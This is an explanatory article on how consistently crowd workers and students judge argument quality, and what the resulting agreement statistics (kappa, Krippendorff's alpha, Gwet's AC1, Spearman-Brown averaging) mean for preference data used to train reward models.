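# How reliably lay raters judge argument quality, and what this means for preference data

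## What does it mean to judge an argument's quality reliably?

Argument quality can mean the soundness of an argument's reasoning, its power to persuade, or its usefulness in settling a dispute. It now matters in practice to companies that build language models. These companies ask people which of two answers is better and use the recorded choices, called preference data, to train and test their models. Some of these people are specialists, but many are lay raters, such as crowd workers and students, who have no training in argumentation or in the subject at hand.

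When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can train a model on the result of that check. Arguments about the death penalty can't be checked this way, so the training signal is only as good as the rater's judgment of reasoning. Researchers have measured that judgment many times, but their figures are easy to misread. Whether 70% agreement between two raters is respectable or close to worthless depends on how often they would have agreed by chance and what each took "better" to mean.

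### What "better" can mean

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, discuss two short posts from an online debate portal that both defend the claim that advancing the common good is better than personal pursuit. In argument A, the poster writes that people who strive for the common good can change the world forever, and names the American founding fathers, Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as people who did so and are honoured for it. In argument B, the poster writes that the common good is the better endeavour because giving is better than receiving, then repeats the point with an image of a helping hand. Crowd workers judged A more convincing, and gave as reasons that it was more credible and better thought through.

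A is probably better reasoned than B, though not by much. B's only premise nearly restates its conclusion, while A gives examples. But those examples show only that work for the common good can bring achievement and fame, not that it is better than personal pursuit, and Edison, who ran companies and held more than a thousand patents, is an odd example of selflessness. A may well be more persuasive, since its famous names are likely to impress an American audience. Neither post does much to settle the question, and neither author addresses the objection that people who follow their own ambitions often benefit everyone else. So a rater could choose A for its reasoning or for its famous names, and the recorded choice would be the same.

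Argumentation scholars have long separated these qualities, though not always under the same labels. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the theories and merges them into one taxonomy with three main qualities. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for drawing it. It is effective if it persuades its audience or strengthens the agreement of people already on the author's side. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. The taxonomy also has eleven narrower criteria under these three and a score for overall quality, making fifteen in total.

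| Main quality | Criterion | An argument meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | its premises are rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together give enough support to make the conclusion rational |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | it makes the author seem worthy of trust |
| | Emotional appeal | it stirs feelings that open the audience to the author's case |
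| | Clarity | its language is correct and unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | its language fits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | the audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and the way the author puts them |
| | Global relevance | it helps people reach a final conclusion on the issue |
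| | Global sufficiency | it rebuts the counterarguments that one could anticipate |

Cogency is a looser standard than soundness in formal logic, which requires true premises that entail the conclusion. Few everyday arguments are sound, and often nobody can establish whether their premises are true, so the taxonomy requires premises to be "worthy of belief" rather than true.

The three main qualities also affect one another. Good reasoning helps persuade people, and an argument that persuades nobody is unlikely to resolve a dispute. But an argument can be strong in one quality and weak in another. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument against the death penalty: everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates that right. The argument is logical and clearly worded. A reader who has just followed a brutal murder case may still reject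 the premise, and another may accept it but think that some other consideration matters more.

When three experts scored 304 debate-portal texts from 1 to 3 on every criterion, their scores for overall quality correlated at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness. Good arguments may tend to be good in every respect, or even experts may struggle to keep the criteria apart, and the correlations can't show which is true. Overall quality correlated much more weakly with clarity (0.45) and credibility (0.52). On answering counterarguments, 231 of the 304 texts got the lowest score and only one got the highest, so raters of such material will rarely see counterarguments answered well.

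Lay raters usually get no such list. In the debate-portal study, the crowd workers only had to say which of two arguments was more convincing. Wachsmuth and colleagues took 736 pairs that the experts had also scored and checked whether the crowd's winner had the higher expert score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the two orderings always match) was 0.59 for cogency, 0.59 for effectiveness, 0.63 for reasonableness and 0.64 for overall quality. Since the correlation was no higher for effectiveness than for the other dimensions, the crowd labels look more like holistic judgments than judgments of persuasiveness, although the taxonomy paper classes them as measures of rhetorical effect.

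Researchers can instead ask lay raters about each criterion, as Wachsmuth and colleagues later did with a crowd, but then they have to reword the criteria for them. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, rewrote the whole taxonomy for undergraduates. For local acceptability, experts had to decide whether they rationally thought a premise was true, or at least saw no reason to doubt that it might be. The students read, "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." This keeps only the weaker half of the experts' test. The change is small and probably unavoidable, but students' and experts' scores may differ partly because the two groups answered different questions.

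### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers usually use human judgments to change a model. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write two answers to the same prompt. A rater picks the better one, and the developers record the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. They then train a reward model on many such records. This is typically a copy of a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Finally, they have the original model generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At this last stage, the reward model replaces the rater, and no human reads most of the answers.

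To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The common one comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952, as *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) recounts. Suppose each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

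P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each record, the reward model scores both answers, the formula gives the probability of the choice the rater made, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

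When seven in ten raters prefer argument A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.85 points. The formula gives the same lead whether all ten found the choice close, or seven were certain of A and three were equally certain of the other argument. When every rater prefers A, no finite lead fits best, because widening the gap always lowers the penalty. Unanimous preferences therefore affect the scores more strongly than anything else in the data, and their effect is just as strong when the raters are all wrong.

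The record also leaves out the reason for the choice. According to the same textbook, the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and that two reasonable raters may differ. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that a reward model need not recover the exact size of the true rewards as long as it ranks the answers correctly. But this result does not help if the raters themselves rank the answers wrongly.

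Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify tastes, with a separate training stage for problems whose answers a program can verify. This division seems sensible for much of what chatbots do. It fits contested arguments badly, because the soundness of the reasoning matters and no program can verify it, so the rater's preference has to cover both style and substance.

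### Consistent is not the same as correct

Reliability is how consistently raters judge the same argument, while validity is how well their judgments track what they are supposed to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 degrees on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4 on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. It would still be more reliable if the factory had printed its scale three degrees too high, even though every reading would be off by about three degrees.

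An invented case shows how raters can agree about arguments and all be wrong. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive. Argument A is that the test is wrong only 5% of the time, so this person is 95% likely to be ill. Argument B is that among a thousand people, about fifty healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the chance is about 2%. B is correct. Now suppose that every rater prefers A, which is shorter and sounds like common sense, and that the same thing happens on a hundred similar pairs. Every measure of agreement reaches its maximum even though every label is wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008) make the general point in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* with the example of two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both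 be mistaken about what happened.

If raters contradict one another, Artstein and Poesio reason, then either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the material. This reasoning works well enough for cogency, because if one rater thinks the premises suffice and another doesn't, one of them has probably made a mistake. It works less well for effectiveness, because persuasion depends on the audience, and two people who report that different arguments persuaded them can both be right. When raters must choose "the more convincing argument", their disagreement combines mistakes with real differences in what persuades them. For training, the important distinction is between random error, which tends to average out over many raters, and shared bias, which does not.

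### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters can agree by chance, and they do so more often when there are fewer labels or when one label is much more common than the others. Two people who label at random will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. If two raters each apply one label to 95% of items, chosen independently and at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of them.

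Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

kappa = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

The bottom of the fraction is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the top is the improvement the raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

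Two raters who each label the same 100 arguments "good" or "bad" and agree on 70 have a raw agreement of 0.70. If both use "good" half the time, expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If both use "good" 80% of the time, expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

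| | Both say "good" 50% of the time | Both say "good" 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it good | 35 | 65 |
| Both label it bad | 35 | 5 |
| They differ | 30 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two classes. They agree on six of the ten, and alpha is 0.095. Alpha is useful mainly because it is flexible. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can count a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. But alphas are hard to compare across studies because studies can weight disagreements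 differently. In a second example from the same paper, with four observers, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if all mismatches count equally and 0.849 if larger gaps count for more.

The right-hand column of the table looks paradoxical, and statisticians disagree about what to do with it. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) argues that kappa overstates how much agreement is due to luck. On this view, raters agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and a lopsided result suggests that they rarely guessed, since random guesses would have split more evenly. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters call "good". When p is 50%, chance agreement is 0.50 under both coefficients. When p is 80%, it falls to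 0.32 under AC1 but rises to 0.68 under kappa, so AC1 is 0.56 on the data that give a kappa of 0.06.

In Gwet's simulations where 95% of cases truly belonged to one category, kappa underestimated the true reliability by roughly a third to 60%, and AC1 by about 2% at most. But these simulations assume that a rater who isn't guessing is always right, which may not hold when raters judge arguments.

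Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. When one label dominates, raters can agree often just by applying it indiscriminately, so what matters is whether they agree on the rare label. In the example, each rater called 20 arguments bad, but they agreed on only 5 of them, and chance would have given 4. The kappa of 0.06 is therefore a better guide than the AC1 of 0.56 to whether these raters can spot a bad argument. Using AC1 is not a mistake, but when it is high and kappa is low, one label usually dominates, and the table of raw counts is then more informative than either figure.

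Pairwise comparisons, the usual format of preference data, avoid much of this trouble. If researchers randomize which argument appears first, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Absolute ratings, where a rater scores one argument at a time on a fixed scale, are more vulnerable to the problem. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that their student raters gave top marks more often than the experts did, which can skew the distribution of labels.

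Researchers disagree about how high the agreement figure should be. Medical researchers often follow a scale on which 0.4 to 0.6 counts as moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Content analysts, who code texts for social research, are stricter, and Krippendorff came to regard 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". The stricter standard may be unattainable for anyone using the taxonomy of argument quality. Three experts applied the taxonomy to the debate-portal texts, using guidelines that they and their colleagues had refined after a pilot round, and the two who agreed most reached an alpha of 0.51 on overall quality.

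## How far do lay raters agree with one another?

Crowd workers who judge arguments one at a time agree only a little more often than they would by chance. In the largest collection of such judgments, the average kappa between raters is 0.12. Workers who compare two arguments can agree more, and the best-known kappa for pairs is 0.42. But that figure comes from pairs chosen because they were likely to have a clear winner, and it excludes raters who often disagreed with the rest. Two studies from 2026 with a broader mix of pairs found agreement of only 0.12 and 0.19.

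### Four crowd-rated corpora

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, paired arguments of 10 to 110 words from two debate portals. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same debate. For each of the 16,927 pairs, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the more convincing argument or called the two equal, and had to write a short reason. Workers were instructed to be objective and not to judge whether the position was true.

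Both arguments in one pair support compulsory physical education in schools. The first is full of misspellings and includes the claim that lack of exercise caused 112,000 deaths in 2011. The second is a claim that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four workers preferred the first, for reasons that included its statistics and its focus on health. The fifth called the two equal because neither cites evidence. This is arguably the most careful judgment of the five, since the first argument gives no source for its figure, but it counts as an error under a majority vote.

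Habernal and Gurevych report no kappa or alpha, because other researchers had disputed whether these measures suit crowdsourcing. They used MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement with other workers, then infers the most likely label for each pair. In a pilot study, the best-ranked worker on each pair matched the inferred label 93.5% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary workers, because it covers only the best-ranked worker on each pair and MACE inferred the labels from the workers' own votes.

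Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM collected about 6,300 short arguments from debate-club members and the public for *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019). They had 15 to 17 crowd workers judge each argument or pair of arguments. For single arguments, workers said whether they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech use the argument as it stood, whatever their own opinion on the topic. For about 14,000 pairs, they said which argument "would have been preferred by most people". The second question has workers predict what most people prefer, so two workers who prefer different arguments can still give the same answer.

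Much of the same team then put the yes-or-no question to ten workers for each of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019, *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*). The fourth corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20, has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was built from 41,859 comparisons, using three plain questions: which text has the better logical structure, which has the better style of speech, and which would be more useful in a debate. According to Webis (2020), the research group that released the corpus, workers could also declare a tie. Only one worker answered each question about each pair, so nobody can calculate how far the workers agreed.

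| Corpus | Question | Raters per item | Filtering | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | Which argument is more convincing? | 5 | MACE; removal of copied or nonsensical reasons | None reported |
| Toledo and colleagues, single arguments | Would you recommend it to a friend? | 15–17 | Stance tests; removal of raters who disagreed on stance or said "yes" at least 80% of the time | Kappa 0.10 |
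| Toledo and colleagues, pairs | Which would most people prefer? | 15–17 | Quality tests; removal of raters whose average kappa was below 0.15 | Kappa 0.42 |
| Gretz and colleagues | Would you recommend it to a friend? | 10 | Stance tests; 600 workers chosen for past agreement | Kappa 0.12 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Which is better in logic, style or usefulness? | 1 | Approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work | Cannot be calculated |

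These corpora are old for the field, but researchers still train and test on them. *Persuasion Index* (2026), for instance, bases its measure of persuasiveness partly on the Habernal-Gurevych pairs and the IBM pairs.

### What a kappa of 0.12 means

Gretz and colleagues chose their raters more carefully than most, using only a group of 600 crowd workers who had agreed well with others on the team's earlier tasks. For each rater, they averaged the kappas with all other raters who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The mean of these averages was 0.12. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, this would mean that two raters gave the same answer about 56% of the time. "Yes" was more common, so raw agreement was probably higher, with more of it due to chance.

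The raters could tell an argument from a non-argument. On payday loans, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" got the top score of 1, while "i think the same as you, they should ban" got 0.09. Raters disagreed about most of the collection, which falls between these extremes.

Some of the disagreement may come from the yes-or-no format. Suppose two raters would rank ten arguments in the same order, but the lenient one recommends the best eight and the strict one only the best two. They agree on four of the ten arguments. They would agree on 3.2 by chance, so their kappa is (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.12. Raters can therefore have a kappa this low even if they agree perfectly about which arguments are better. But leniency probably doesn't explain all the disagreement, because agreement can be just as low when raters compare two arguments and leniency plays no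 part.

Gretz and colleagues could also rule out the explanation that the workers weren't reading the arguments. Workers also had to say whether each argument supported or opposed the topic, and for a fifth of the arguments this question was a hidden test with a known answer. The researchers removed anyone who failed more than 20% of the tests, typically 5% to 10% of the workers. Agreement on stance among the rest was 0.83.

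These tests catch people who click at random, but they don't check whether a worker can judge reasoning. The comment "i think the same as you, they should ban" is plainly in favour of a ban, and a worker who notices this passes, whatever they say about its quality. A worker who reads every argument and identifies its stance also passes, even if they then recommend all the long ones or judge quality at random.

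Toledo and colleagues had found the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.69 on stance and 0.10 on quality, and attributed the low agreement on quality to the subjectivity of the task. They may be right, but kappa can't separate differences in taste from mistakes. In either case, one rater's "yes" is very weak evidence of how another rater will answer.

### Comparing two arguments or scoring one

Raters are likely to agree more when they compare two arguments than when they score each one, because they needn't decide what counts as good enough, so leniency doesn't affect their choice. The lenient and the strict rater above would agree on every pair. Gienapp and colleagues add that people who don't know the subject are often unsure which point on a scale to choose, and that raters seldom treat the steps of a scale as equal.

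Toledo and colleagues' agreement figures of 0.10 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs seem to support this, but the two tasks differed in more than format. They used only pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which excluded the closest calls. For pairs, they asked which argument most people would prefer, while for single arguments they asked whether the rater would recommend it. They also filtered raters by their judgments of quality in the pair task, but only by their judgments of stance and how often they said "yes" in the single-argument task. Matching the two arguments on length worked in the opposite direction, because it probably removed a cue that raters would have agreed on. The format may well account for much of the gap, but the study can't show how much.

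Recent studies suggest that having raters compare arguments in pairs isn't enough to produce high agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks compared arguments for persuasiveness. Two raters agreed 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), seven crowd workers compared each of 1,386 pairs of debate excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker or called them equal. Alpha was 0.188. Both alphas are much closer to IBM's 0.12 for single arguments than to its 0.42 for selected pairs, though the comparison is loose because the materials differ.

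*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) reports higher figures. Groups of five raters, drawn from students and crowd workers, said which of two texts they found more convincing or called them equal. Alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.61 across five datasets, but this was only between the two raters in each group who agreed most. Each group judged only 20 pairs of texts, so even if all five raters had answered at random, the two who agreed most would probably have reached an alpha above 0.2.

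Chen and Eger also found that a majority of the five raters chose the same answer on 62% to 85% of the pairs. Five raters choosing at random among three answers would produce a majority 63% of the time, so the bottom of this range is no better than chance. All five raters agreed on at most 16% of pairs in any dataset, compared with about 1% for random answers.

Absolute ratings don't always produce low agreement. Gienapp and colleagues recount that Swanson and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers rate arguments on a slider and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.42, meaning that 42% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the items. They were rating how easily a reader could understand the argument, which is a narrower question than whether to recommend it. *PVP* (2025), a collection of images rated for persuasiveness, reports agreement close to zero, even after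 the researchers merged neighbouring scores. Agreement may depend as much on what raters judge as on the rating format.

Scoring arguments individually and comparing them in pairs usually produce the same winner when the difference is large. In Toledo and colleagues' data, the argument with the higher individual score also won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. Gretz and colleagues included closer pairs. When scores were at most 0.25 apart, the higher-scored argument won only about 65% of the time, even though they had first discarded pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agreed. A developer could use either format to weed out very poor arguments, but neither reliably settles close calls.

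### Building a ranking from pairs

Comparing every pair of arguments in a large set takes far more judgments than rating each argument separately. A set of n arguments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, while the number of single ratings grows in proportion to n. Toledo and colleagues had 879 arguments that social media does more harm than good. Rating each one ten times would take 8,790 judgments, while comparing every pair once would take 385,881.

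Raters don't need to compare every pair of arguments. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, that is some evidence that A would beat C. Researchers can fit the Bradley-Terry model to the recorded choices, as developers do when they train a reward model. Unlike a simple count of wins, the resulting scores account for the strength of each argument's opponents. The method needs a chain of comparisons that links all the arguments, and it cannot give a finite score to an argument that has won or lost every comparison. Gienapp and colleagues solve both problems by adding an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against every real one.

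One study tested how many comparisons could be skipped, using 20 topics with 32 arguments each from the Habernal-Gurevych corpus. Each topic has 496 pairs with five votes per pair, or 2,480 votes. The researchers divided the arguments into four groups arranged in a ring, compared each argument only with those in its own and the two neighbouring groups, and used one vote per pair. The ranking from these 368 votes correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from all 2,480. With 176 votes, the correlation was 0.82. Adding votes on new pairs worked slightly better than adding second votes on pairs already compared. The sampled votes were part of the full set, which makes a high correlation somewhat easier to reach. The study shows that a few votes can reproduce the crowd's ranking, but it did not test whether that ranking is right.

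Gienapp and colleagues paid about $269 for each of their three questions, or 21 cents per argument. They estimate that having five workers score each argument on a graded scale would have cost about $150, or 12 cents per argument. They argue that the extra money buys more reliable labels, but they collected only one vote per pair, so they couldn't check this in their own data. In *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) propose a hybrid of direct scoring and comparison, and report that it tracks the true values better with much less annotator work.

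A ranking makes sense only if preferences don't run in circles, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Toledo and colleagues checked 892 sets of three arguments and found no circle in 96.2% of them. Random choices would avoid a circle 75% of the time, so the result is good but less striking than it looks. Habernal and Gurevych built their ordering by adding the most confident pairs first and dropping any that would close a circle, which removed about 35 of the 400 decided pairs in an average topic. Consistent preferences don't show that raters judge well, since a crowd that always preferred the longer argument would never produce a circle.

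### What averaging can and cannot do

If single votes are noisy, researchers can collect more of them. Suppose each rating is the sum of a part that raters share and an error that is the rater's own, and let rho be the shared part's portion of the variance. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the errors by k. The shared portion of the average is then rho / (rho + (1 − rho)/k), which rearranges to the Spearman-Brown formula:

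reliability of the average = k × rho / (1 + (k − 1) × rho)

The result is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k raters. The table uses 0.12 (from Gretz and colleagues) and 0.42 (from Toledo and colleagues' selected pairs) as rough stand-ins for rho.

| Raters averaged | rho = 0.12 | rho = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
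| 30 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The average score from ten raters per argument, the number Gretz and colleagues used, has a reliability of about 0.58. A reliability of 0.80 requires about 30 raters, and 0.90 requires 66.

Strictly, the formula needs the correlation between single ratings, or an intraclass correlation, rather than kappa. For yes-or-no answers, kappa equals the ordinary correlation if both raters say "yes" equally often, and otherwise it is lower. The lenient and the strict rater have a kappa of 0.12 but a correlation of 0.25. Some researchers report one of these correlations directly. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which studies how people rate interpretations of text rather than arguments, the intraclass correlation for single ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55. For the average of three raters, the formula gives 0.74 to 0.78.

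The stand-in nonetheless works well for Gretz and colleagues' data. They randomly split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five and calculated a score from each. The two scores correlated at 0.42, and the formula predicts 0.41. For Toledo and colleagues' single arguments, the formula predicts 0.44 from a rho of 0.10 and panels of seven. The actual correlation was 0.53, perhaps because they used only arguments with at least 14 valid votes. They also had workers judge 500 pairs again some months later, and the two sets of vote shares correlated at 0.81. The pairs came from the part of the corpus where at least 70% of raters had agreed on the winner, so this figure doesn't apply to close calls.

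Majority votes also agree with one another more than individual judgments do. In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2020), workers decided whether a short summary point matched an argument. Agreement was 0.38 between individual workers and 0.63 between the majority votes of two groups of seven.

Averaging can't remove a bias that raters share, and the formula counts that bias as agreement. As more raters are added, reliability therefore approaches 1 for any rho above zero, even if the crowd's standard is far from the one researchers had in mind.

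In Robinson and colleagues' debates, two raters often disagreed about a pair of excerpts, but the crowd's ranking of the 22 debaters, which drew on 882 judgments of each, was very stable. Left-leaning raters alone produced almost the same ranking as the whole crowd (alpha 0.99), and so did right-leaning raters (0.92), partly because each subgroup's votes also counted towards the whole. The debaters were 13 students and nine systems built on now-dated language models such as GPT-4o, and every system ranked above every student.

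The researchers also ranked the debaters by who had won under formal rules, where a debater lost by conceding or by withdrawing the opening claim. A student came first, and this ranking's alpha with the crowd's was only 0.41. The formal ranking is a weak standard, because the language models judged whether they had conceded and the rules favor stubborn debaters. The crowd workers had also been asked about persuasiveness, not logic. The study shows that hundreds of noisy votes can produce a firm ranking that differs a good deal from one based on another standard of argument, but it doesn't prove the crowd wrong.

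### Keeping the raters who agree

Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping raters who often differ from the others. This is sensible when those raters are careless, because random answers carry no information about the arguments, and removing them improves both reliability and validity. Chen and Eger hid three instructions in their texts as attention checks, and 38% of crowd workers failed at least two. But a rater may also differ from the others because they are more careful.

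Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of arguments. The longer argument is better reasoned in 60 pairs and worse reasoned in the other 40. Six raters always choose the longer argument, and four always choose the better reasoned one. Two raters picked at random agree on 79% of pairs on average, and 76% of all votes are correct. The four raters who judge by reasoning have the lowest average agreement with the others. If a researcher drops them, agreement rises to 100%, but the share of correct votes falls to 60%. The majority labels stay the same, but the researcher no longer sees the 6–4 splits, which might have been a sign of the problem.

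| | All ten raters | The six who agree most |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two raters | 79% | 100% |
| Correct votes | 76% | 60% |
| Correct majority labels | 60% | 60% |
| Pairs with a split vote | 40 | 0 |

Toledo and colleagues' procedure for pairs carries this risk. Besides dropping raters with low kappas, they used test questions about quality rather than stance. They took the answers from the crowd's own judgments, at first using pairs whose arguments the crowd had scored far apart individually, and later pairs on which at least 90% of raters had agreed. Workers who failed a test received an alert, so the tests also taught them what the majority preferred. The answers for such obvious pairs may well have been right, and workers could contest a question that seemed wrong. Still, the kappa of 0.42 partly measures how well the remaining workers had learned to match the crowd.

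Gretz and colleagues used a gentler method, giving less weight to raters who agreed less with others. When this changed which of two arguments scored higher, new raters agreed with the weighted score 59% of the time. These raters came from the same selected group, so the result suggests that weighting predicts the group's judgment slightly better, but it doesn't show whether the group judges well.

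Agreement can depend heavily on who does the rating. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches annotated under the same guidelines, mainly because the annotators differed. A researcher who tries several groups and keeps the one that agrees most can therefore report a high alpha without improving anyone's judgment. Some procedures nearly guarantee a high alpha. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense judgments about duration, the researchers repeatedly filtered crowd responses until alpha reached at least 0.6 in every batch, then reported an average of 0.68.

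Dropping items has a similar effect. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reuses the image ratings from *PVP*. Alpha was 0.151 on the original scores from 0 to 10, 0.292 after the researchers reduced them to yes-or-no votes, and 0.500 after they also discarded every item on which fewer than 75% of the votes agreed. Toledo and colleagues likewise kept only 9,100 of their 14,000 pairs for training. Clearer labels are easier to learn from, but a model trained on them sees few of the close cases. The agreement figure for the remaining items also does not show how raters would handle the removed ones.

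## How close do lay raters come to experts?

The average of ten crowd ratings follows expert scores for overall quality fairly well, but a single lay rater does so poorly. Even the result for averaged ratings is hard to interpret, because the experts in these studies agree only moderately with one another. The most careful expert ratings of arguments come from a project that had no lay raters.

### Ten crowd ratings against three experts

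In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 crowd workers score the same 304 debate-portal arguments as the three experts on all fifteen criteria, with ten ratings per argument. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the average of the ten crowd ratings and the average of the three expert ratings. They also split the crowd ratings into two groups of five and compared each group with the experts.

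| Criterion | All ten raters | First five | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Appropriateness | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Local acceptability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.18 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| Global sufficiency | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.27 |

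The two experts who agreed most had alphas between about 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the criterion. Many of the crowd's alphas fall in the same range, so Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd handles the task "almost as well as the experts".

These figures overstate how close lay raters come to experts, because the expert figures compare one person with another, while the crowd figures compare an average of ten people with an average of three, and averaging removes much of the random error. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fairer comparison, between individual raters on the same 304 arguments. Alpha on overall quality was 0.44 for the experts and 0.14 for the crowd.

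Random error doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between crowd and experts either. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of ten crowd ratings with an alpha of 0.14 has a reliability of about 0.62, and an average of three expert ratings with an alpha of 0.44 has about 0.70. If both groups were measuring the same thing and differed only in random error, their averages should correlate at the square root of 0.62 × 0.70, or about 0.66. The actual alpha was 0.43. This rough calculation suggests that the crowd either used the scale differently or had a different idea of quality.

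Alpha can drop sharply when two groups use the scale differently. Suppose the experts' averages for three arguments are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the crowd's are 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. Both groups rank the arguments in the same order, yet alpha based on squared differences is −0.29. Something like this probably happened with global sufficiency, which is about answering counterarguments. The experts gave most of the texts the lowest score on it, so a crowd that gave middling scores would have rated them much higher than the experts did.

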